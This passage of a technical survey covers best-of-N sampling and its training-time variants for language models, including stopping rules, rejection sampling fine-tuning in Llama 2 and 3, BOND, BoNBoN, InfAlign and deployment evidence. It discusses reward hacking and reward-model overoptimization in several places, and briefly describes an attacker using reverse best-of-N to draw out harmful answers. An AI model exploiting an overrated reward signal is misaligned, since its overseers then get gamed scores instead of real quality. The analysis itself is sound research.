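Drawing one answer at a time is slow. In the example above, 50 samples would run one after another on an average prompt, and 13% of prompts would need more than 100. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches and count delay as a cost. If the best answer in the first batch has rank u, a second batch of n answers raises the best rank by an average of

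(1 − u) − (1 − u^(n+1))/(n + 1)

With n = 8, the expected gain is 0.032 if u = 0.9 but only 0.0015 if u = 0.98. The system draws the second batch only if this gain exceeds the combined cost of the samples and the expected wait. Suppose each sample costs 0.0005 and each second costs 0.01. With u = 0.9, a second batch is worthwhile if it will take one second (a total cost of 0.014) but not if it will take five (0.054). The time taken by the first batch helps predict the time for the second, so the system draws a second batch less often when the server is busy. In simulations, the method matched best-of-N's reward at a lower combined cost. Accounting for delay helped most when delays varied widely. The simulations gave the method the exact expected delay of the second batch, which a real system would have to estimate.

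Savings look larger when the fixed N is very large. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a method that groups equivalent answers and tests after each sample whether to stop. It used 196 samples on average instead of 512 and saved 61.7% of the GPU time, but still took about 23 GPU-minutes per query. Best-of-512 was also a weak baseline because, according to the paper, reward hacking had reduced its accuracy to 69.8%. A smaller fixed N might have been more accurate and used less compute.

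Stopping early can also lower accuracy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) separates a problem's scores into a lower and a higher group and stops early if the lower group is more spread out. This helps if the lower group contains the wrong answers, because with enough samples a wrong answer will get the top score. But if the reward model gives wrong answers the higher average, the lower group contains the correct answers, and one of these would eventually have been selected with a larger N. Requiring the two groups' averages to differ by at least one point reduced these harmful cases to 0.40% of problems, while the rule could still stop 57% of possible reward hacking cases.

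### Cost and delay compared

The table assumes answers of L tokens. "Extra training" means training beyond the language model and the reward model.

| Method | Tokens generated | Scorer calls | Delay before the first visible token | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N · L | N | One full answer | None |
| Tokenwise control | L | One per token | One token | Prefix scorer |
| Blockwise best-of-K | K · L | K per block | One block | Prefix scorer |
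| Speculative Rejection, starting with N answers | Well below N · L | All remaining answers, every round | One full answer plus scoring pauses | None |
| AdaBoN, averaging N per prompt | N · L on average | N on average | Up to two full answers | None |
| One-at-a-time stopping | 15–35% below N · L in tests | One per answer | Every sampled answer in turn | None |
| Two-batch stopping | Varies with scores and delay | One per answer | One or two full answers | Small regression on other prompts' scores |

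The delays for methods that draw answers in batches apply only if the hardware can generate a whole batch in parallel. Otherwise, some candidates have to wait and the delay grows with N. Only tokenwise and blockwise selection can show the beginning of an answer before the rest is generated, so they suit long answers that a user reads as they appear. The other methods suit work where only the finished answer matters, and AdaBoN is most useful when many prompts arrive together.

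A developer can also do the selection before release, by fine-tuning the model on selected answers. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma model on answers that RMOD had selected for 16,000 prompts. With a single sample per prompt, the fine-tuned model won 57.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, close to RMOD's 59.1%, and generated text about ten times as fast as RMOD.

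## Training a model on its own selected answers

Fine-tuning a model on answers selected by best-of-N moves the extra sampling from every use of the model to its training. Meta used best-of-N this way to make training data for Llama 2, though papers often cite Llama 2 as an example of best-of-N at inference time. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on imitating best-of-N, makes this mistake in its introduction but describes Llama 2's method correctly later.

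### From selected answers to a trained model

Rejection sampling fine-tuning has four steps, as Lambert explains in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook:

1. Choose a set of prompts and train a reward model.
2. Draw N answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every answer and keep the best ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers, with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

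The loss for each kept answer is −log π(y|x), which falls as the answer becomes more probable. The loss doesn't include the reward score, so the reward model affects training only by selecting the answers. The simplest option is to reuse prompts from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, though Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting.

Step 3 can keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, the best scores per prompt are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall would keep two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule is risky with an ordinary reward model because its scores have no common zero across prompts, so a high score may reflect the prompt more than the answer.

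Lambert's code for the method includes a control that fine-tunes the same model on randomly chosen answers. If training on the selected answers doesn't produce a better model than training on the random ones, either the reward model doesn't reliably score good answers above bad ones or the samples don't differ enough.

A developer can repeat steps 2 to 4 with the newly trained model. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-N applied to best-of-N is the same as best-of-N². If each round copied best-of-N perfectly and the reward model never changed, two rounds of best-of-8 would equal best-of-64. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-65,536, which is about 10 nats from the starting model. Few operators could draw that many samples for every question, but sixteen rounds of training are feasible. Repeated training can therefore overoptimize the reward model even if N is small in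 every round.

### Llama 2: five rounds and a late addition of PPO

Meta used RLHF to train five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model, V1 to V5. Until V4, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again.

Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate answers. The smaller models were trained on the selected answers, so they were imitating a stronger model as well as learning from the selection. Meta left studying the effect of this to future work.

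Between rounds, Meta collected new human comparisons of answers from its latest models and retrained its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. These updates matter more when training on selected answers than when reranking a fixed model's answers, because each round changes what the model writes, and a reward model can quickly become less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. By the end, Meta had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. It also checked its chat models with a separate reward model trained on public data and found no sign that the scores were drifting away from human preferences.

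Through V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before it. One side effect, which Meta noticed by reading outputs, was that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. The likely cause of the decline is that a small loss of skill in one version passes into the next version's training data, where nothing corrects it unless the reward model gives good rhymes higher scores.

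The best sampling temperature (1.2 to 1.3 after RLHF) also changed during training, so Meta had to keep readjusting it. Training on winners probably makes a model's answers more alike, so a higher temperature is needed to get candidates that differ enough to choose between. To estimate the possible gain, Meta plotted the highest and median rewards among up to 100 samples. As N grows, the maximum rises while the median stays the same, and the gap between them is the most that fine-tuning on the best answer could add.

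Meta describes rejection sampling as differing from PPO in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, all from the same model, while PPO generates one answer per prompt from a model updated at the previous step. Repeating rejection sampling over several rounds reduces the difference, since later samples also come from an updated model.

Llama 2 doesn't show whether rejection sampling or PPO is better. PPO always started from a model already trained with rejection sampling, so any gain from PPO came on top of that training. Later versions also had newer reward models, more preference data and a larger pool of selected answers. A fair test would start both methods from the same supervised model, with the same reward model and the same compute.

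The results suggest that rejection sampling alone can improve a chat model substantially. Meta's reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta introduced PPO. But these reward models came from the same program that selected the training answers, and Meta acknowledges that they may be biased toward its own system. Human raters preferred the final 70-billion-parameter model, which was also trained with PPO, to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which makes the two about equal.

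### Llama 3 and later practice

For Llama 3, Meta kept the selection step and replaced PPO with DPO. In each of six rounds, Meta first collected new human comparisons. It then sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward. It mixed these answers with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-written data, fine-tuned the pretrained model on the mixture, and finished with DPO on recent human comparisons.

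Lambert's procedure fine-tunes the same model that generated the answers. For Llama 3, Meta instead started each round of fine-tuning from the pretrained model, so changes to the weights didn't accumulate across rounds, although errors in the selected answers could still carry over.

Meta also used other methods besides the reward model to clean its data. It removed examples with too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and used Llama 3 to rate the rest. The reward model's scores and Llama 3's ratings often conflicted. Meta kept an example if either the reward model placed it in the top quarter or Llama 3 gave it the highest rating, because this combination found the most good examples in an internal test. A conservative ensemble does the opposite, rejecting an answer if even one score is low.

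Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta was comparing methods to use after rejection sampling, so the result doesn't show how rejection sampling compares with either one.

Sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, even when it is done only once. Meta more than doubled its throughput by managing GPU memory better, partly by storing each prompt once and sharing it among all the candidate answers.

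Lambert, whose textbook covers practice up to 2026, calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. Developers can apply it after supervised fine-tuning, after RLHF, or after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It has no standard implementation, so developers have to settle most of the details by experiment, such as which prompts to use and how many answers to draw.

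### Why the winners alone teach slowly

Fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-N selects minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over those answers. This loss is lowest when π equals π_N, the distribution of best-of-N's answers. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a single sample from the trained model would therefore be as good as an answer from best-of-N.

Small experiments have been less encouraging. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on best-of-8 answers and saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues trained GPT-2 on selected movie reviews, using a positive-sentiment classifier as the reward model, but couldn't get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence this way.

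One likely reason is that selection affects each answer much less than chance does. Best-of-8 answers come from a distribution at most 1.2 nats from the starting model's. An answer of 100 tokens can easily contain 100 nats of random variation in content and wording, and the loss trains the model to imitate all of it. The model therefore needs many examples to learn the effect of selection.

This would also explain why the same loss worked better elsewhere. Meta repeated the training over several rounds, with much larger models and a lot of data. Son and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on answers selected block by block, which changes the distribution of answers far more than selecting once at the end.

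### Learning from the losing answers as well

Best-of-N discards N − 1 answers, and these also carry information. Gui and colleagues use the lowest-scoring one. For each prompt, they measure how much more the model favors the best answer over the worst than the starting model did:

g = log( π(best) / π(worst) ) − log( π₀(best) / π₀(worst) )

If π were exactly best-of-N, this would equal (N−1)(log u_best − log u_worst), where u is again an answer's rank among the starting model's answers. Its average would be

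c = (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

which is 1 for N = 2 and 18.15 for N = 8. The BoNBoN method minimizes

−α log π(best) + (1 − α)(g − c)²

Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005 so that the two parts contribute about equally. The squared part is the IPO loss, with a target calculated from N instead of tuned. On its own, it lets the model reach the target by making both answers less probable, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which tended to be very long in their experiments. The −log π(best) part prevents this. Meta added a similar term to DPO in Llama 3, partly to keep preferred answers from losing probability.

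Gui and colleagues present best-of-N as the solution to both parts of the loss, but it only approximately minimizes the squared part. That part pushes every pair toward the same gap c, while under best-of-N the gap varies between pairs. For N = 2, the distribution that minimizes the squared part multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(2u), while best-of-2 multiplies them by 2u. Both factors increase with the rank u, but best-of-2 almost never returns the lowest-ranked answers, which the other distribution still sometimes returns.

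In a test on dialogue with N = 8, the trained model won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model. True best-of-8 would win 88.9%, and best-of-N would win 85% with N between 5 and 6, so the model kept most of the gain with a single sample. The same reward model judged the comparisons and supplied the preference labels for training, so the 85% figure measures how well the model imitates selection. People might prefer its answers less often.

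DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only with much larger side effects, including answers almost twice as long on average. Gui and colleagues also found that pairs made from the model's own answers were much better training data than the original datasets' pairs. They had relabeled the original pairs with the same reward model, so the difference came from the answers and not from noisy human labels.

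Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead build pairs from the answers that statistical rejection sampling accepts, and use them for preference optimization. West-of-N, a 2024 method that Sessa and colleagues mention, uses best-of-N to generate synthetic preferences that improve the reward model itself.

### Matching the whole distribution

Fine-tuning on winners reduces the divergence KL(π_N‖π), which is large when the trained model rarely writes answers that best-of-N often returns. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_N), is large when the trained model often writes answers that best-of-N rarely returns. Minimizing one can produce a very different model from minimizing the other. In the earlier example of four equally likely bicycle summaries, best-of-4 returns D about 68% of the time. The table compares best-of-4 with the untrained starting model and with a model that always writes D.

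| Model | KL(π_N‖π) | KL(π‖π_N) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| Always writes D | infinite | 0.38 |

The untrained model is closer to best-of-4 by the first measure, and the model that can only write D is closer by the second. Training on the first measure alone may leave a model's probability spread over too many answers, while training on the second alone may cause the model to collapse onto a few.

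Sessa and colleagues therefore minimize a weighted average, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − α) · KL(π_N‖π) + α · KL(π‖π_N)

They usually set α to 0.5. Reducing KL(π_N‖π) is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-N answers. Reducing KL(π‖π_N) takes reinforcement learning, because it averages over answers that the trained model itself writes. Substituting the formula for π_N gives, when no answers tie,

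KL(π‖π_N) = KL(π‖π₀) − (N − 1) · (average of log u(y)) − log N

The last term is constant. Minimizing the rest is the same as solving the usual KL-regularized problem with log u(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N−1), so N = 8 corresponds to β ≈ 0.14. Amini and colleagues arrive at nearly the same objective. Their method, variational best-of-N, minimizes only KL(π‖π_N), using PPO.

When log u replaces the score as the reward, only an answer's rank matters, as in best-of-N itself. The logarithm also makes differences in rank matter most among bad answers, since moving from rank 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much reward as moving from 0.5 to 1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make reward hacking less likely. Reward hacking would still be possible, because an overrated answer still gets the highest reward available.

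Ranks aren't directly observable, so both groups estimate them by drawing extra answers from the starting model and counting how many score lower. This becomes harder as N grows. At N = 100, mistaking a rank of 0.99 for 0.98 reduces an answer's target probability by a factor of 2.7. Amini and colleagues concluded that 250 samples per prompt were enough because a statistical test could no longer detect a difference between the estimated distributions and those from 600 samples. But the test found a difference for only 6% of prompts even with five samples, so it isn't very sensitive. The training results are better evidence that a small number of samples is enough, since models trained with 32 per prompt did about as well as those trained with more. Computing the ranks with 32 samples took ten minutes on one GPU.

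In tests on news summaries with N set to 4, 8 and 16, weighting the two KL terms equally brought the trained model close to best-of-N by both measures. Using only KL(π‖π_N) raised the average log rank about as much. Using only KL(π_N‖π) raised it much less, which agrees with the other two groups' finding that plain fine-tuning on winners is slow.

To avoid a large N, Sessa and colleagues repeatedly train the model toward best-of-2 of a slowly moving copy of itself, called the anchor. This method, J-BOND, needs only one answer per prompt from the model being trained and two from the anchor. The model is fine-tuned on the better of the anchor's two answers. Its own answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. The value −log 16 makes the reward correct on average for an answer of median rank. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter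 of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log 0.5.

After each step, the anchor moves typically 2% of the way toward the model. No fixed N limits this process, so the reward and the KL divergence both keep rising as long as training continues. The developer has to choose when to stop training instead of choosing N. Google used J-BOND for several models it released in 2024, including the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1.1.

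### Comparisons with PPO and REINFORCE

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same reward model. They ran REINFORCE with four KL penalties between 0.001 and 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than any of the REINFORCE runs. But both methods were trained to maximize the reward model's score, so a higher score doesn't show that people would prefer J-BOND's answers.

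Amini and colleagues compared variational best-of-N with PPO, DPO and BoNBoN on positive movie reviews, training each at many regularization strengths. Best-of-N itself did best. They then counted the trained models on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other trained model was better on one measure without being worse on the other.

| Method | Share of the front for win rate and KL | Share of the front for average reward and KL |
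|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 7% or less | 7% |

These shares also depend on how many settings each method ran and how widely those settings varied. PPO used a library's default settings, so tuning might have improved its results.

Amini and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and scored the results with a larger reward model not used in training. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. True best-of-100 was better than both. On one example post, the PPO summary scored 4.59, the variational one 6.79 and the best-of-100 one 9.18. The test used only one regularization strength per method, N = 100 for variational best-of-N and β = 0.05 for PPO, so some of the difference may come from how strongly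 each method optimized.

BoNBoN's poor results here conflict with Gui and colleagues' finding that it beat DPO and IPO by a wide margin. Each group reports that its own method did best, which is common when researchers run competing methods themselves. How the baselines are implemented and tuned probably matters as much as the choice of loss.

A later experiment helps explain why these methods do better than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with an answer's rank u as the reward, without trying to imitate best-of-N. On two dialogue tasks, this gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than BOND, BoNBoN, IPO, or PPO on the original scores. On Reddit summaries, it was about as good as the best of these methods. It also matched GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt at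 every step. Much of the advantage of imitating best-of-N may therefore come from comparing answers within each prompt, which a developer can do using ranks alone.

### Training a model that will be sampled N times

Ordinary training improves a model's average answer, but best-of-N depends on the best of several answers. These goals can conflict when an operator plans to use best-of-N on the trained model. Nakano and colleagues proposed training models specifically for best-of-N after they found that PPO added little to best-of-64 in WebGPT.

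Suppose one trained model always writes answers of rank 0.7, and another writes answers of rank 0.95 half the time and 0.4 the other half. With a single sample, the steady model wins 70% of comparisons with the starting model, and the variable model wins 67.5%. If all three models use best-of-4, the steady model still returns an answer of rank 0.7, which beats the best of four answers from the starting model only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so training has made it worse than the starting model for this use. The variable model almost always has at least one answer of rank 0.95 among its four and wins 77% of the time.

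Balashankar and colleagues therefore maximize the inference-time win rate, in which both the trained model and the starting model use best-of-N, minus a KL penalty. They prove that the solution is also the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with a different reward. For best-of-N, the new reward is a function Φ of the rank u, and it increases at the rate

N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1)

where F(u) is the probability that an answer from the trained model ranks below u. The factor F(u)^(N−1) is the chance that the model's other N − 1 answers all rank lower. If they don't, this answer won't be selected, and improving it makes no difference.

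At the start of training F(u) = u, so for N = 4 the rate is 16u⁶. It is 0.25 at the median, 8.5 at rank 0.9 and 16 at the top. This is almost the opposite of log u, the reward for imitating best-of-N, which increases fastest at the bottom. A model that answers with one sample should avoid bad answers, but a model with four tries can still do well despite some bad answers if it also writes more excellent ones.

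F depends on the trained model, which in turn depends on the reward, so the exact Φ has to satisfy two equations at once. Balashankar and colleagues solve them numerically, which doesn't require a language model, because with continuous scores the solution depends only on N and β. They also found that the simple function e^(10u) works almost as well for N = 4. With this function, about 63% of the possible reward lies in the top tenth of the ranking. The full method has three steps:

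1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the starting model and use them to estimate the rank of any new answer.
2. Convert the rank into the reward e^(10u).
3. Run PPO with this reward and the usual KL penalty.

They tested it with PaLM 2 models against IPO, BOND, BoNBoN and PPO on the original scores. With N = 4, its inference-time win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative's on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on Reddit summaries. In further tests on helpful dialogue, the advantage held for N = 2 and N = 32. The reward function wasn't designed for 32 samples, so this result suggests that an operator doesn't need to know the exact N in advance.

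The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model trained on the same preference datasets, and it agreed with their human labels about 77% of the time. It may share some errors with the reward model, and this matters more here than in ordinary training. A reward concentrated at the top of the ranking trains the model to produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too high. Best-of-N then selects among these answers using the same scores. The ranks are also rough estimates. With 100 samples, they can be off by 0.1, which would change the reward by a factor of 2.7.

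The same approach can protect a model against an attacker who runs best-of-N in reverse, sampling N answers and using the most harmful one. Balashankar and colleagues trained a model for this case with the reward −e^(−10u), which increases fastest at the bottom of the ranking. When they compared the worst of four answers from each model, the trained model's answer was the less harmful one up to 5% more often than with the best alternative method.

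## Who has used best-of-N, and why

Papers often introduce best-of-N as the leading method of inference-time alignment. Huang and colleagues call it "one of the most widely used inference-time alignment methods" and later "the most widely used". Sriraman and Block (2026) refer to its "widespread practical use". Researchers use best-of-N a great deal, but there is much less evidence that companies use it to choose the answers people get from commercial chatbots.

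### What the claim rests on

Huang and colleagues cite six papers when they first make the claim, but none for the stronger version, "the most widely used". Of the six, only WebGPT used best-of-N to choose a finished system's answers. Meta used it to select training data for Llama 2, and Stiennon and colleagues used it to test metrics and collect comparisons. Gao and colleagues used it to study imperfect reward models, as did Eisenstein and colleagues. Mudgal and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method.

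The name "rejection sampling" adds to the confusion. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls rejection sampling a popular way to optimize a policy, and cites Llama 2 and a 2022 Anthropic paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that RLHF papers also use the term for keeping the top k answers, which makes sense for training but not for replying to a user.

Citation counts are also a poor guide to how widely best-of-N is deployed. Lambert notes that papers on RLHF training methods often include it as a baseline. These papers add to the count whether or not anyone deploys the method.

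### Systems that showed people the selected answer

In 2022, DeepMind built two systems that chose their replies with best-of-N. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions and quotes a web page as evidence. It sends the question to Google Search, writes several answers from each of the top pages, and presents the one that a reward model scores highest, so the scores determine the source as well as the wording.

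The table shows how often human raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of factual queries with short answers, and from ELI5.

| Answer shown | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
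| Reinforcement learning with best-of-N | 74.8% (N = 64) | 66.9% (N = 16) |

Best-of-64 improved the supervised model by 30 and 22 points on the two question sets, while reinforcement learning alone improved it by about 10 points on each. As in WebGPT, best-of-64 had the advantage of far more compute per question. It isn't clear whether reinforcement learning helps when combined with best-of-N, because the results conflict. Each set had only about 120 questions, and the 90% margins of error are 6 to 8 points.

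GopherCite also replies "I don't know" if the winning answer's score is below a fixed threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. The threshold requires scores that are comparable between questions, which training on comparisons alone doesn't guarantee. The reward model also learned to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported, which may have made its scores more comparable. But selection didn't make the answers more truthful on a test built around common misconceptions, since a web page can support a false claim.

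*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's other system, Sparrow, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. For each reply, Sparrow writes four answers without searching and four based on search results, then shows the user the one with the highest combined score:

σ(r − r̄) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the answer's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on a validation set, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule i. The first factor is the chance that people would prefer the answer to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

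The geometric mean penalizes a single broken rule only lightly. Raters probed 18 of Sparrow's rules. If the formula covers those 18, an answer that almost certainly breaks one (p = 0.01) and follows the rest still has a second factor of 0.77. An answer two preference points above average would then score about the same as a fully compliant answer 0.8 points above average. Many developers would want a serious violation to rule an answer out completely.

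Best-of-8 raised preference rates for the prompted, supervised and reinforcement learning versions of Sparrow. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-8 gave the best results overall, both in raters' preferences and in resisting attempts to make Sparrow break rules. In WebGPT, by contrast, combining the two methods added little. Part of Sparrow's gain may come from choosing between answers with and without a search, which its training left to the best-of-8 selection step.

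According to Menick and colleagues, Google's chatbot LaMDA also sampled many replies and used another network to pick the final one, but that network wasn't trained on pairwise preferences.

Anthropic used best-of-N to generate replies for crowdworkers while collecting preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an interface where workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Best-of-N models, usually with N = 16, supplied 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, or 44% of the total. Workers pointed out that these models replied more slowly, so Anthropic raised their pay. In the final phase, Anthropic mostly used models trained with RLHF instead.

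Comparisons between better replies were valuable because Anthropic's preference models were less accurate when both replies had high scores. One reason was that the data contained few such pairs. Best-of-N depends on accuracy in this range, because the top candidates among 16 tend to have high scores.

GopherCite, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant show that best-of-N can work in a system that replies to people. However, the people in these studies were paid raters and crowdworkers, so the results don't show how common the method is in products.

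### Benchmark scores from parallel attempts

*Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports using a similar method on benchmarks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic used the equivalent of 256 independent samples, each with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, and a learned scoring model to pick the answer. The scoring model kept improving the result beyond the limit of majority voting. But Anthropic also states that parallel sampling of this kind "isn't available in our newly-deployed model".

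Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported parallel attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The method had three steps:

1. Write several patches for each problem.
2. Discard those that break the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
3. Use an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

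This raised Claude Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. Each model solved about 35 more problems. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for the tests and the scoring model, so the gain from the scoring model alone is unknown.

Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation "arguably misleading" because users couldn't access the version with the higher scores. Most published GPQA scores probably don't have this problem. Epoch AI ran its own GPQA tests on top models and found no significant differences from the scores the companies reported, although such a comparison could miss a gain of a few points.

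Anthropic gives the number of samples for Claude 3.7 but not for Claude 4, and it doesn't explain in either announcement how it trained the scoring model. Lambert writes that chat services often use "related techniques" in their "Pro" tiers, but he names no product and gives no source. These techniques could include majority voting or merging several drafts. A user who receives one answer can't tell from the text whether the system wrote others, so companies may use best-of-N without any public evidence of it.

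The claim that best-of-N is the most widely used method also depends on what counts as inference-time alignment. If the term covers any way of changing a model's outputs without changing its weights, it includes system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and classifiers that detect dangerous inputs. Anthropic used both in Claude 3.7, together with new training, to protect it from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. These measures are almost certainly more common in products than best-of-N. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to research and to methods that use a reward model to steer or select answers.

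### Preferences, correctness and unit tests

The scorers in these systems also measure different things. A preference reward model predicts which answer people will like, a correctness verifier predicts whether an answer is right, and a unit test runs code and checks the result. Best-of-N can use any of them, but only a preference reward model makes it an alternative to RLHF for qualities such as helpfulness and tone.

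| Use | Examples | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown to people | WebGPT, GopherCite, Sparrow | Preference reward models, with rule models in Sparrow |
| Collecting human comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Preference reward models |
| Training data | Llama 2, Llama 3 | Preference reward models, with other filters in Llama 3 |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3.7, Claude 4 | Learned scoring models, with regression tests for code |
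| Experiments and baselines | Gao, Eisenstein, Mudgal and their colleagues | Mostly preference reward models |

A perfect checker removes the risk of overoptimization. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, such a checker finds a correct answer among 16 attempts 81% of the time, and more attempts raise that chance. But a patch can pass every visible regression test without fixing the bug, so Anthropic still needed a scoring model to choose among the patches that passed.

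GPQA and SWE-bench measure correctness, and Anthropic doesn't disclose whether its scoring models were trained on human preferences or on correctness labels. The Claude results are therefore good evidence that sampling several answers in parallel and selecting one improves accuracy, but weak evidence that best-of-N makes a chatbot more helpful or less harmful.

### Why researchers choose best-of-N

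Best-of-N needs only text from the model it samples, so a researcher can send the same prompt to a commercial API 16 times and score the replies on another machine. PPO needs the model's weights, and tokenwise control needs its next-token probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun note that best-of-N can be added to almost any model, including one already trained with PPO or DPO.

Best-of-N also makes it easy to change the reward model, whereas PPO requires training the policy again. A researcher who has saved the candidates can rescore them without generating new text, and can compare ten reward models on the same answers. An operator can also change a safety rule and have it apply to the next reply.

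Best-of-N has one main setting, N, apart from the sampling temperature, and the pooled estimator can evaluate every smaller N from the same samples. Its results are also easy to reproduce, because anyone with the saved answers and scores will select the same winners, while a new PPO run can give different results because of its random seed or small details of the code.

These advantages probably explain much of best-of-N's popularity in papers. They matter most in research, where people often compare many reward models on a few thousand prompts and may not be able to retrain the language model. A company that owns its model and answers millions of questions needs them less and pays far more for the extra samples.

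### When training becomes cheaper

If PPO training takes T GPU-seconds and each extra best-of-N candidate takes c GPU-seconds to write and score, the two methods have used the same amount of compute after

T / ((N − 1) · c)

answers. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, or 27.6 million GPU-seconds, to train their larger model with PPO. Suppose each extra candidate takes one GPU-second, an invented figure. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra candidates per answer, so it has spent as much as PPO after about 1.84 million answers. The break-even point changes in proportion to the cost of a candidate:

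| N | 0.1 GPU-seconds per candidate | 1 GPU-second | 10 GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92 million answers | 9.2 million | 920,000 |
| 16 | 18 million | 1.8 million | 180,000 |
| 64 | 4.4 million | 440,000 | 44,000 |

If each candidate takes one GPU-second, a researcher who tests best-of-16 on 1,000 prompts uses about four extra GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of 320 GPU-days. A service would reach the break-even point in five years at 1,000 answers a day, or in less than two days at a million answers a day.

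How often the developer replaces the model also matters. At 50,000 answers a day, best-of-16 breaks even with PPO after 37 days, so it remains cheaper if the developer releases a new model every month and has to repeat the PPO training each time.

Collecting data is another low-volume use. Anthropic gathered 54,000 comparisons with best-of-N models (52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness), which required at most 108,000 selected replies. With N = 16 and one GPU-second per candidate, the extra samples would take about 19 GPU-days. Anthropic's model had 52 billion parameters, so each candidate probably took longer, but even at ten GPU-seconds the total would be well below 320 GPU-days.

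The calculation leaves out the reward model and its human labels, because both methods need them. It also leaves out any PPO tuning runs, which would raise the break-even point. Most importantly, it assumes the two methods produce equally good answers. GopherCite's best-of-64 answers were much better than single answers from its reinforcement learning model, and some operators would pay for that difference on every question.

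An API customer usually can't train the model with PPO and pays for every sample. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 at its release, so a 500-token answer cost about 4 cents and best-of-16 would have cost 60 cents, not counting the prompt and the scoring. That may be reasonable for a legal summary but not for casual conversation, and training the model usually makes more sense for mass use.

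### Models that reason before they answer

A model can also use extra compute to reason for longer within a single answer, instead of writing 16 separate ones. It can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7's accuracy on mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. If a model can correct its own mistakes, selecting among several answers might no longer help.

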